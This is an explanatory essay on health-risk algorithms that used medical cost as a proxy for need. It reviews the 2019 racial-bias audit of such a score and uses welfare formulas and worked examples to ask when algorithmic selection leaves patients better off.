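# Does Being Evaluated by an Algorithm Leave People Better Off? Evidence from Health-Risk Scores That Used Cost as a Proxy for Need

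## How health-risk scores choose patients, and what Obermeyer and Emanuel said about them

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illness extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary-care visits. The help is expensive and places are limited, so a health system with tens of thousands of patients has to choose who gets one. Doctors and nurses can choose based on what they know of their own patients. Many health systems also rank patients by a risk score, a number that an algorithm gives each person. Such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates cited by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), hereafter the "2019 audit".

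Using a score to make part of this choice could help or hurt patients. Even if a score is very accurate at what it predicts, relying on it can send the nurse to the wrong people.

### What a place in a programme gives a patient

The programme at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began in August 2006 as a trial scheme for Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to *Managing high-risk patients* (Kodner, 2015), each patient had a nurse case manager, who worked in the primary-care practice and looked after about 180 to 220 people. The nurse assessed the patient during the first three months, drew up a care plan with the doctor, telephoned at least once every four to six months and made home visits when they seemed necessary. If the patient went to the emergency department, the nurse got an email and a pager message. A pharmacist reviewed the patient's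 medicines, of which the average candidate took between 12 and 13.

The hospital chose 2,619 patients for the programme from 15,230 Medicare patients. It used each patient's past costs and a risk score from a formula that Medicare had originally commissioned to set its payments to private insurance plans. Doctors who reviewed the names agreed that these were their sickest and most complex cases. Patients could refuse, but 88% of the original pool accepted. The nurse, in consultation with the doctor, then used judgement to sort the enrolled patients into three levels of priority and gave the most time to the top level.

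### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally the places would go to the patients who would benefit most, where benefit means how much better off a person would be with the help than without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because each patient either gets the nurse or does not. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest need, meaning those who are or will be the most ill, will also benefit the most. This assumption turns a causal question into a prediction problem, which algorithms are good at solving.

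Need is easier to measure than benefit, but it still can't be looked up as a single value. In a 2023 interview with The Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, Obermeyer pointed out that no dataset has a variable called "get sick". The signs of illness are spread across blood pressure readings, kidney tests, hospital stays and prescriptions. Developers tend to predict spending instead, because it is a single figure that every insurer already has and sick people generally cost more.

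In machine learning, the label is the outcome that developers train an algorithm to predict, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. The algorithm in the 2019 audit used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race) to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its label was therefore cost, which was a proxy for need, and need stood in for benefit. A score whose label is cost is a cost score, and one whose label is future illness is a need score.

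*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that using cost as a proxy for need is a problem because patients with similar past needs but different access to care will probably have different past costs. Someone who cannot get time off work to see a specialist, for example, has no specialist's bill. An algorithm trained to predict costs will rank that person too low, and predicting costs more accurately will not help. This is label bias, a systematic error that arises when the label (here, cost) differs from the outcome that matters, and differs more for some people than for others.

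Using need as a proxy for benefit is also doubtful, and clinicians seem to recognise this when they choose patients. In *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management*, Vogeli and colleagues (2016) found that when doctors put forward patients for one programme from among those already judged high-risk, they favoured those who had not used hospice care. This is probably because a dying patient has great needs but little to gain from a nurse whose job is to prevent the next hospital admission. Clinical need also counted for much less at this step than it had in deciding who was high-risk.

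### How the score and the doctor shared the decision

The 2019 audit studied patients at a large, unnamed academic hospital. Obermeyer said in the interview that the health system ran the algorithm three times a year. Patients above the 97th percentile went automatically onto the list for enrolment. For each patient between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the primary care doctor received information from the patient's records and insurance claims, along with a prompt to consider whether the programme would help. Obermeyer said the rest were never considered.

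For every 1,000 patients, the score alone put forward about 30, doctors considered about 420, and about 550 dropped out without anyone looking at them. The score therefore only partly replaced human evaluators. It replaced them completely at the bottom of the ranking and largely at the top, but in the middle it determined only which patients doctors considered.

Even among patients with the highest scores, enrolment was not fully automatic. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the observations in the audit's sample, less than half the 3% expected if everyone above the 97th percentile had joined. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed enrolment largely to how doctors responded to the scores, and also to administrative rules, such as those based on which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Obermeyer's later description, in which the top few percent simply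 got in, seems to oversimplify this process.

In an October 2019 letter quoted by Government Technology, New York regulators identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company replied that the score is only one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient matters most. This is a reasonable point about patients in the middle band, but it doesn't apply to those below the 55th percentile, whose doctors never received the prompt.

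Other health systems divided the work differently. Partners HealthCare, the network to which Massachusetts General belongs, had 63,629 Medicare patients in the scheme that Vogeli and colleagues studied. Its algorithm flagged patients who had a minimum cost score from the same Optum product and particular combinations of chronic illness and hospital use. It flagged 7,651 people, or 12%, but none were enrolled automatically. After the network had removed those who had died, moved or been reviewed the year before, doctors and nurses reviewed the remaining names, judged 86.3% of them to be high-risk and referred 77.2% of that group to the programme. Because they reviewed only flagged patients, this route gave them no occasion to consider the other 88%.

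Mixing the two methods is reasonable. Hong, Siegel and Ferris (2014), in *Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients*, found that effective programmes combined quantitative and qualitative ways of identifying patients. Claims data arrive late, often leave out treatment for addiction, and contain little about poverty or a patient's home. A doctor may know the missing information but does not have time to review thousands of people from scratch.

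The doctors' part of the process was also inconsistent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Vogeli and colleagues found that the share of listed patients whom a practice considered high-risk ranged from 36% to 99%, and the share it referred from 18% to 96%. Some of this variation may reflect what each practice could already offer its patients, and the researchers could not determine how much was bias. Still, similar patients registered at different practices could have had very different chances of referral, so any comparison between the score and doctors' judgment needs to specify which doctors.

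### What Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote in 2016

Three years before the audit, Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician then at Harvard, wrote a short article about algorithms in medicine with Ezekiel Emanuel, a specialist in medical ethics and health policy at the University of Pennsylvania. The article, *Predicting the Future*, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2016. Obermeyer also worked on the audit, but the two papers are about different things. Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) mainly offered an optimistic forecast.

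Obermeyer and Emanuel expected machine learning to change three areas of medicine on different timescales, starting with prognosis. Existing formulas for a patient's chance of dying used only a handful of variables because a person had to enter them by hand, whereas an algorithm could draw thousands from electronic records. In their unfinished work on metastatic cancer, they could already identify large groups of patients with death rates close to 100% and others with rates as low as 10%. They thought such tools would come into use within five years.

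Obermeyer and Emanuel's boldest prediction was that algorithms would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists within years rather than decades. They noted that software could already replace the second radiologist who reads a mammogram, and researchers have since tested this in a randomised trial. They expected diagnosis to take longer, about a decade, partly because doctors do not agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis for conditions such as sepsis. They accepted that medicine would have winners and losers, but expected patients to be the "biggest winners".

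The technology has arrived about when it was forecast to, at least for diagnosis. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reported on a Harvard-led study in which an OpenAI model matched or outdid well-trained physicians at emergency triage scenarios, at recommending tests and at managing cases. That supports the forecast about accuracy, but a test of diagnostic skill cannot settle the separate forecast about patients.

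Obermeyer and Emanuel also gave three cautions. First, algorithms can overfit, meaning they learn accidental patterns in their training data and then do badly on new patients; the remedy is to test them on data from a different population or period. Second, data collection can be biased. For example, lactate, a blood measurement, might predict death well, but doctors order it only for a small and unrepresentative group of patients. Third, predicting an outcome does not establish its cause, however many variables the algorithm uses.

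The first caution, about testing on fresh data, would not have caught the problem with cost scores. A cost score can easily pass such a test, because the test measures how well it predicts cost. UnitedHealth's response to the audit stressed that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The caution about data collection comes closer, but it concerns measurements that are missing for some patients. An insurer can have a complete and accurate record of what every member cost and still have a poor record of how ill they were. The point about causation is relevant to the step from need to benefit, though Obermeyer and Emanuel did not apply it to choosing patients for a programme. They welcomed insurance claims as a rich source on patients' medical histories, and did not discuss cost as a proxy for need anywhere in the article.

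Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published that critique in *Science* in October 2019. Emanuel was not an author, so the argument should not be attributed to Emanuel. Vogeli had led the Partners study, and Mullainathan was then an economist at the University of Chicago. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Obermeyer and Mullainathan designed the study and did the analyses, and all four helped write the paper. The four found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and traced the gap to the use of cost as the label. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), who re-audited the score on synthetic data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, credit the finding to the same paper.

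Emanuel's more recent writing remains optimistic, as it was in 2016. In September 2026 he co-wrote an opinion piece titled *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. The physician Robert Wachter, replying to a related article by Emanuel and three co-authors, agreed that AI would eventually make sense of messy real cases. But Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, found the argument too techno-optimistic because it neglected what doctors bring to an encounter beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and how much patients might go on valuing it. They disagree partly about what should count as a patient being better off, an issue that risk scores also raise.

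### Better off than what?

Suppose a patient who is quite ill is at the 50th percentile of a cost score. The score has failed this patient, but whether the patient would have done better without it depends on the benchmark, which is how the health system would otherwise have made the decision. If a doctor with time to think about every patient in the practice would have decided, the patient has probably lost something. If an overworked doctor would have referred whoever came to mind, the patient may have lost nothing. And if the alternative was the same software trained to predict illness instead of cost, even a score that works better than the doctors' judgment could be a poor choice.

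The answer also depends on the measure. A programme may cut spending without making anybody healthier, or improve health without saving money. Another measure is the burden of evaluation, meaning the time, delay, appeals and lack of reasons a person faces, apart from the decision itself. A score calculated from insurance claims takes none of the patient's time, but a patient who is screened out may never learn that there was a decision to question.

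Finally, the number of places is fixed, so a different ranking helps some patients at the expense of others. The welfare change is the total gain or loss to the people evaluated when the algorithm replaces the benchmark or is used alongside it. This total could be positive even if Black patients, or patients who struggle to get to a clinic, end up worse off. Whether a risk score leaves patients better off therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with, the measure used, and which patients are considered.

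## Theory: what has to be true for an algorithm to make the people evaluated better off

Comparing a risk score with a doctor's judgment requires working out who gets help under each, what the help does for them, and what burden the evaluation places on everyone who goes through it. Economists who study how to ration a treatment already have most of the tools for this. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) sets out the standard approach, which goes back to Manski (2004) and Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018). A person's outcome is whatever it would have been without help, plus the effect of the help if the person gets it. A planner looks for the rule for assigning help that maximizes the average outcome.

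### The welfare change as a sum

In a comparison of two rules, the outcome each person would have had without help drops out, because it is the same under both. What remains is the effect of the help on the people whom the two rules treat differently. It makes sense to add the burden of evaluation, and a weight for each person in case some people's gains should count for more. For person i, let:

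- Dᵢ be 1 if the person gets the help and 0 if not
- tᵢ be the benefit of the help to that person
- bᵢ be the burden of evaluation, in the same units as the benefit
- wᵢ be how much a unit of gain to that person counts (1 for everyone, if all count equally)

The welfare change is the sum over everyone evaluated:

Σ wᵢ × [(Dᵢ under the algorithm − Dᵢ under the benchmark) × tᵢ − (bᵢ under the algorithm − bᵢ under the benchmark)]

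The difference in D is 1 for someone who gets help only under the algorithm, −1 for someone who gets it only under the benchmark, and 0 for everyone else. If the help does nothing for anyone, t is 0 for everyone and even a perfect ranking makes nobody better off, so trials of the care programmes themselves matter.

The sum includes only the people being evaluated, so it leaves out an insurer's savings. Economists do have a ratio, the marginal value of public funds, that compares recipients' gains with public spending.

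It also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets help. This isn't quite right for care management, because a nurse with unusually demanding patients would presumably have less time for each. A score that filled the programme with sicker patients might therefore lower the benefit for all of them.

### Swaps, and the people who get nothing

Suppose a health system has 1,000 places, and 900 patients would get the nurse whether the score or the doctors chose. If everyone has the same weight, the welfare change is the total benefit to the 100 people the score brings in, minus the total benefit the 100 people it pushes out would have received, minus any increase in burden. So a score could rank the whole population far better than doctors do and still change welfare very little, if the two disagree mainly about people who were never close to getting a place.

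The burden term does not shrink in the same way, because people bear the burden whether or not they get a place. For a score computed from insurance claims it may be close to zero. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities have used to decide which homeless people get housing, is much more demanding. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it involves an hour-long conversation with a caseworker, including many sensitive questions about stigmatised parts of a person's life. If a city interviews 1,000 people for 100 homes, 900 of them answer those questions and get no home. (Delay can count either as a burden or as a reduction in the benefit of help that arrives late, but not as both.)

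The benchmark can be a set of administrative rules rather than an expert's judgment. Liu and colleagues call what an organisation would do without a predictive model the "bureaucratic counterfactual", and often that means applying eligibility categories by hand. In the research on housing vouchers that they cite, the priority categories reflected a loose mix of local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and nobody had designed them around a particular housing outcome. An algorithm might improve on categories like these fairly easily.

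### Four patients and two places

Consider a programme with two places and four candidates. The benefits are invented, and a real health system would not know them.

| Patient | Rank by cost | Illnesses | Benefit from the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2nd | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3rd | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4th | 5 | 5 |

Patient A might have had an expensive operation that went well. Patient C may be too ill for a nurse to change much. Patient D could be someone with severe diabetes who rarely gets to a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues cite severe diabetes as a condition where a programme might help a great deal, because lowering blood sugar can prevent catastrophic complications.

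There are several ways to fill the two places:

| Method | Patients chosen | Their illnesses | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost score | A and B | 7 | 5 |
| Need score | C and D | 11 | 6 |
| Ranking by benefit | B and D | 8 | 9 |
| First doctor | A and C | 10 | 2 |
| Second doctor | A and D | 9 | 6 |

The cost score is clearly flawed because it misses the two sickest patients. Whether it leaves the four patients worse off depends on which doctor would otherwise have chosen. If it replaces the first doctor, Patient B is chosen instead of Patient C, a gain of 3. If it replaces the second doctor, Patient B is chosen instead of Patient D, a loss of 1. Drawing lots would produce 5.5 on average, so the cost score is slightly worse than chance and the first doctor is much worse.

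Switching from the cost score to the need score raises the total benefit by only 1, making it equal to the total under the second doctor. The need score selects Patient C, who is the sickest but would benefit little from the nurse, and leaves out Patient B, who is the least ill but would gain 4.

The table includes a column of illnesses because researchers can usually observe illness. Judging the five methods by how many illnesses they reach would put the first doctor second, just behind the need score, and the ranking by benefit fourth, even though the first doctor does the least good of all five. Evidence that a score reaches sicker people is therefore only indirect evidence that it makes people better off.

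### Need and benefit

A perfect need score would also maximize total benefit if the neediest patients benefited most, as health systems assume, but Patient C is a counterexample.

Liu and colleagues state the contrast formally. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with help, Y(0) the outcome without it, and X everything the system knows about the person. A need score targets people by the expected value of Y(0) given X, which is how badly they would be expected to do without help, and ignores Y(1). The rule that produces the most benefit instead targets people by the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) given X. If there are places for 3% of the population, that rule gives them to the 3% with the largest expected difference.

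Even Y(0), the outcome without help, is easy to get wrong, because historical records usually mix people who got help with people who did not. If a nurse kept some patients out of hospital last year, those patients look fairly healthy in the data, and an algorithm trained on the data will give a low score to people like them. Because the help worked, the next round of places may then go to others.

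The main obstacle to ranking by benefit is a lack of suitable data. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from randomised trials to compare ranking by benefit with ranking by risk. To simulate very accurate estimates of benefit, they let the model see part of the outcomes in advance. Ranking by benefit then did substantially better, even when the estimates were biased. But in most of the trials, the available data were not good enough to estimate who would benefit more. The total of 9 in the example is therefore better understood as an upper limit than as a result a health system could get by buying different software. A system that ranked patients by poor estimates of benefit could easily do worse than one that ranked them by a good need score.

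The gap between need and benefit will vary between programmes. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) cites an analysis of a cash transfer in Kenya which suggests that the people it affected most were not always the poorest. Cash transfers in Kenya are very different from nursing care in Boston, but the finding suggests that the assumption that the neediest benefit most can fail even where it seems most natural.

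### Whose gains count for more

A health system might prefer to help the sickest patients even if it knew how much each patient would benefit. Liu and colleagues accept that putting the neediest first fits common intuitions about need and desert, but they worry that institutions often haven't decided what they are trying to do. For defendants awaiting trial in the United States, for example, some guidance calls for the least restrictive release conditions that will reasonably ensure they appear in court and protect the community. Other guidance gives limited resources to those with the highest need, which can mean choosing different people.

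The health system must also decide how much weight to give each patient's benefit. Suppose it counts each unit of benefit twice for Patients C and D because they have poor access to care. Patient C's benefit now counts as 2 and Patient D's as 10. The cost score still totals 5, but the need score rises from 6 to 12, so its lead grows from 1 to 7. The first doctor's total rises only to 3, so replacing that doctor with the cost score is still an improvement. The second doctor's total rises to 11, so replacing that doctor with the cost score now lowers the total by 6 instead of 1. Ranking by unweighted benefit gives 14 and remains the best option. The need score would overtake it only if the weight were more than 4, because Patient C's one unit would then count for more than Patient B's four.

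*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* describes a method for running this calculation backwards, inferring the weights from whom a programme actually helps. If a health system knew all four benefits and still chose Patient C over Patient B, it would be acting as if one unit of benefit to C were worth more than four units to B. In practice, it has probably just misjudged the benefits. The inferred weights are only as reliable as the benefit estimates behind them, which Sharma and Wilder found are often poor.

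A planner can also favour the worse-off without deciding in advance which groups deserve extra weight. Burgh and Melo consider planners who dislike bad outcomes, such as one who looks only at the average outcome among the worst-off tenth, whoever they are. For the four patients, suppose that each illness takes one point off a health scale that starts at 10, and that benefits are measured in the same points. Patient C is the worst off either way, at 4 if Patients B and D get the nurse and at 5 if Patients C and D do. A planner who cared only about the worst-off patient would therefore prefer the need score, even though its total benefit is 3 points lower.

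Whether this matters in practice seems to depend on the data. In an application to American college attendance, Burgh and Melo found that a planner averse to bad outcomes would shift college places towards people with lower welfare. In data from a job-training experiment, the same aversion did not change the allocation.

### Why accuracy is not welfare

The cost score in the example is perfectly accurate about cost, and the need score about illness, but neither gets more than two-thirds of the available benefit. The second doctor finds only one of the two sickest patients but does as much good as the need score.

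*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes a school that tries to maximise the impact of its aid by making its predictions as accurate as possible. This can favour students who are better at looking qualified, and it ignores how much each student would gain from passing the exam.

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that accuracy and welfare can come apart even for one person facing a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an algorithm either flags a person or does not, and the person either has some trait or does not. They set the value of a correct decision to zero, so that only errors count. A false positive (a flag for someone without the trait) is worth γ to the person, and a false negative (no flag for someone with the trait) is worth λ. Either can be positive or negative. If p is the probability of having the trait, the person's expected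 payoff is:

p × λ × false negative rate + (1 − p) × γ × false positive rate

Patty and Penn then take the case where the two errors matter equally, so that γ and λ are the same size. As accuracy rises, the person does better if both are negative and worse if both are positive. If one is positive and the other negative, how well the person does depends on which errors the algorithm makes, not on its accuracy.

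For the algorithms that matter most to people, it is probably normal for the two kinds of error to have opposite effects on the people evaluated. When a judge uses a score to decide whom to detain before trial, for example, a wrongly low score helps a defendant who would reoffend, and a wrongly high score hurts one who would not. Two scores can therefore both be 80% accurate and have different net effects on defendants. If an error in the defendant's favour counts as +1 and an error against the defendant as −1, a score that is wrongly low for 15 of 100 defendants and wrongly high for 5 has a net effect of +10, while one that is wrongly low for 5 and wrongly high for 15 has a net effect of −10.

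When a score is used to give help, errors have the opposite effects. A patient who needs a nurse loses out if the score misses them, but a patient who doesn't need one may still be happy to have one. Patty and Penn's example is a college applicant, who might strictly prefer admission whether or not it is the correct decision. People generally want to avoid both kinds of error only when unnecessary help does harm, as unnecessary surgery does.

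This result applies to individuals and doesn't imply that a health system should welcome errors. Places in a care programme are limited, so a patient who is content with a nurse they don't need is using a place that somebody else needed, and the group as a whole can be worse off.

Detention differs in that judges do not have a fixed number of cells to fill, though the welfare formula still covers it if D is 1 when a judge detains someone and t is negative. An algorithm could therefore leave defendants better off simply by leading judges to detain fewer of them, without ranking anyone more accurately. It could also leave victims of any extra crime worse off, but the sum omits their losses because they are not among the people evaluated.

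Measures of fairness between groups have a similar limitation. Patty and Penn prove that, for yes-or-no decisions where people's preferences do not depend on their group, two groups have equal error rates if and only if nobody, before being classified, would prefer to be in the other group. This gives a common statistical test a meaning in terms of welfare, but the test compares the groups with each other, not with the benchmark. An algorithm could have equal error rates and still be worse for both groups than the judges it replaced.

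### More places or better predictions

A health system can also do more good by adding places. In the four-patient example, a third place would raise the cost score's total from 5 to 6, the same gain as switching to the need score. A fourth place would raise the total to 11, and the ranking would no longer matter because every patient would have a place.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares better predictions with greater capacity, using mathematical models and German data on long-term unemployment. In the models, expanding a programme that reaches only a small share of the population does much more good than a small improvement in prediction, before taking costs into account. Care management programmes, including the one in the 2019 audit, also reach only a small share. However, a place with a dedicated nurse is expensive,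 while training the same algorithm on a different label is probably cheap, so either option could do more good for the same money.

Whether an algorithm makes people better off also depends on the weights. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia with survey data on 4,694 households. The planner could spend money on transfers of $100 or on surveys at $13 each that help predict which households are poor (both in dollars adjusted for local prices). When success meant the number of poor households reached, making a few more transfers helped far more than surveying a few more households. But transfers cost about eight times as much per household, so the best plan was to expand both together.

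Then Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues switched to a standard formula in which money counts for more the poorer the recipient is. With their setting, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. Much of the initial budget now belonged in surveys, reversing the earlier conclusion. Only the definition of a gain had changed, and planners often choose that definition somewhat arbitrarily.

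### When people don't take up the help

In the welfare formula, D records whether someone actually gets help, but an algorithm can usually only recommend that help. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers at an employment service had access to a tool that suggested the programme with the highest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. In theory, this is the right way to rank programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. If nobody acts on a recommendation, D stays the same and so does everyone's benefit.

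Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, model what happens when some people respond. In their worked example there are 100 people and 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for help unprompted, and a 60% chance after a message from the service. The value of helping each person is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. If more people ask than there are places, the service chooses among them at random. The only decision is how many people to contact, and their figures imply the following totals:

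| Share contacted | Expected requests | Average value per person served | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Contacting too few people leaves places empty. Contacting more people than are needed to fill the places can help, because fewer places then go to people who asked unprompted but would gain little. Beyond some point, though, the extra people contacted would also gain little, and they take places from people who would gain more. If the 20 people with the most to gain had taken all the places, the total gain would have been 18. Even with perfect predictions and the best of these four cut-offs, about a fifth of that gain is lost.

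Chan and colleagues also used records of 85,160 patient encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian to simulate alerting a physician assistant to patients who were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The assistant could check only some of the 200 patients on a shift. Cut-offs of a kind that hospitals commonly use led to up to 40% fewer timely detections than the best cut-off.

They then compared two prediction models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model with the lower AUC (0.806 against 0.826) found up to 22.8% more cases in time when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients. AUC averages over the whole ranking, and this model was better in the part that mattered at that capacity. These figures depend on a clinician's estimate of response rates, and they count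 sepsis cases reached in time, not how much the patients benefited.

More of this will apply to some care management programs than to others. Few patients at Massachusetts General refused a place, so refusals cannot have reduced the program's benefit much there. Where the score only prompts a doctor, as it did for most candidates in the 2019 audit, the doctor's response may matter more.

### When the planner waits for better data

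Predictions about a person usually improve with time, as test results and hospital visits accumulate. But Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that the ranking of people can get worse on average even while each person's prediction improves. The people at highest risk tend to suffer the bad outcome first, after which it is too late to help them, and those who remain are harder to tell apart.

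AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, use the same model to ask whether a planner could know when to stop waiting. Each person has a fixed risk that the planner cannot see. In each period, a person gives a warning sign with probability equal to that risk, then suffers the bad outcome with the same probability. Anyone who suffers it can no longer be helped. The planner acts once, helping the people with the most warnings. After three periods without help, someone with a risk of 25% per period has only a 42% chance of still being eligible, while someone with a risk of 5% has an 86% chance. So by the time the warnings have begun to distinguish the two groups, it is too late to help more than half of the high-risk people.

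AlHamidi and colleagues tested 30 combinations of population, time limit and budget. They assumed an unlimited number of people to observe, so small samples added no uncertainty. Two periods of observation were enough to identify the best date for action in only 1 of the 30 cases, three periods in 16, and four periods in 27. In most of the cases where the best date could be identified, it had already passed, so knowing it would help the next group of patients but not the current one. After four periods, the data could identify the best remaining option in 28 cases, and in 27 of them that option was to act immediately.

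Choosing the wrong date often lost little of the attainable gain. AlHamidi and colleagues constructed pairs of populations that look identical after two periods but have different best dates. Every decision rule must lose at least 1.4% of the attainable gain for the median pair, and at least 6.3% for the worst pair. Always acting in the first period did worse in some populations, achieving about 85% or less of the attainable gain in a tenth of the simulated runs.

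All these results assume that the help works completely, so that anyone who receives it is safe for the rest of the period. A real care programme will help some patients much more than others, and we cannot tell which ones by watching how untreated patients fare.

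## An audit of a deployed score: the 2019 study of cost as a proxy for need

In the four-patient example, the health system could look up each patient's cost and illnesses but not the benefit each would get from a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues had much the same limit with real patients. They could use a hospital's risk scores, the bills that followed and the medical records to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill, but not how much a place in the programme would have helped any of them.

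Their sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. It included all the primary care patients whose insurance was under risk-based contracts, which typically make a health system bear some of the loss if its patients cost more than expected. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and as no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data covered 100,009 patient-years (one patient followed for one calendar year). The average age was 51, and 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare.

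The researchers compared each score with the patient's costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict. They took costs from insurance claims, and diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure from the hospital's records.

### Why outsiders rarely see inside such an algorithm

Companies that sell these algorithms usually keep the details secret. Autor (2025) explains in his MIT lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, that researchers therefore often study the algorithms from outside, using workarounds that can document a disparity but rarely identify its cause. An outsider who finds that an algorithm ranks Black patients too low can't easily tell whether the cause is too little data, a missing variable or the wrong label, and each would need a different fix.

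Obermeyer and colleagues got the algorithm's inputs, scores and label by working with the hospital, a customer of the manufacturer. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the results.

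The algorithm was worth auditing because so many health systems used it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an early conference abstract of the study, reported that this one product reached over 70 million Americans.

The patients' records are confidential, so the team released a synthetic dataset of artificial patients that reproduces many of the patterns in the real data. Other researchers have reanalysed it several times, and their findings are useful, though strictly speaking they describe the artificial patients.

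### Equal scores, unequal illness

The main test in the audit was a form of calibration, the property that people with the same score have the same average outcome on the label, whatever group they belong to. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, the test asks whether:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Obermeyer and colleagues ran this test twice, once with cost as Y and once with illness as Y. The first is an ordinary calibration test, because cost was the label. Using illness instead tests whether the score served the hospital's purpose. An algorithm generally can't satisfy all of the many statistical definitions of fairness at once. The researchers chose this one as the most relevant to how the hospital used the score.

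The score did not reflect illness equally for Black and white patients. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic listing, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients were also sicker than white patients at other levels of the score.

A count of illnesses doesn't show how severe they are, so the researchers also compared physical measurements. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

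Earlier clinical trials and long-term studies suggest that differences of this size in blood pressure and blood sugar would correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. These figures are extrapolations, since the audit did not compare deaths. They indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, but they don't estimate how many lives a place in the programme would have saved.

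The programme itself might have changed patients' health or costs during the year. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on the health measures, but the programme may still have affected costs. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found, in the synthetic data, that cost misclassifies illness at quite different rates for patients inside and outside the programme. Closer supervision could explain this, because it leads to more care and larger bills. So few patients joined the programme that they can't have moved the overall averages much, but they would matter more near the top of the ranking.

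Comparing scores by race without accounting for illness would have missed the problem. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile, slightly above the white average at the 50th. Black patients also accounted for 12% of the patient-years in the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which might even look like favourable treatment. Scientific American's report that Black patients tended to receive lower scores is true only relative to how ill they were.

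Comparing each group's share of places with its share of illnesses would not have helped either. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and white patients 1.2, which implies that Black patients had about 18% of all illnesses in the sample, almost exactly their share of the automatic places. But the programme is meant for the few sickest patients, and a group this much sicker on average will usually account for a larger share of those patients than of all illnesses.

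### Swapping patients across the line

To turn the gap in illness into a number of places, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme in which it had disappeared. The simulation works as follows:

1. Draw a line at some score, such as the 97th percentile.
2. Take a white patient above the line and a Black patient below it, and compare how many active chronic illnesses they have.
3. If the white patient has fewer, give the place to the Black patient.
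4. Repeat until the next white patient above the line is as ill as the next Black patient below it.

The swaps don't change the number of places. At the 97th percentile, they raise the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. About 3,000 patient-years in the sample were above that cut-off, so roughly 860 places would go to different patients. The Black share also rises at every other cut-off above the 50th percentile.

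The paper's abstract describes the 46.5% as the percentage of Black patients "receiving additional help", but many patients above the line never joined the programme, so the figure does not measure help received.

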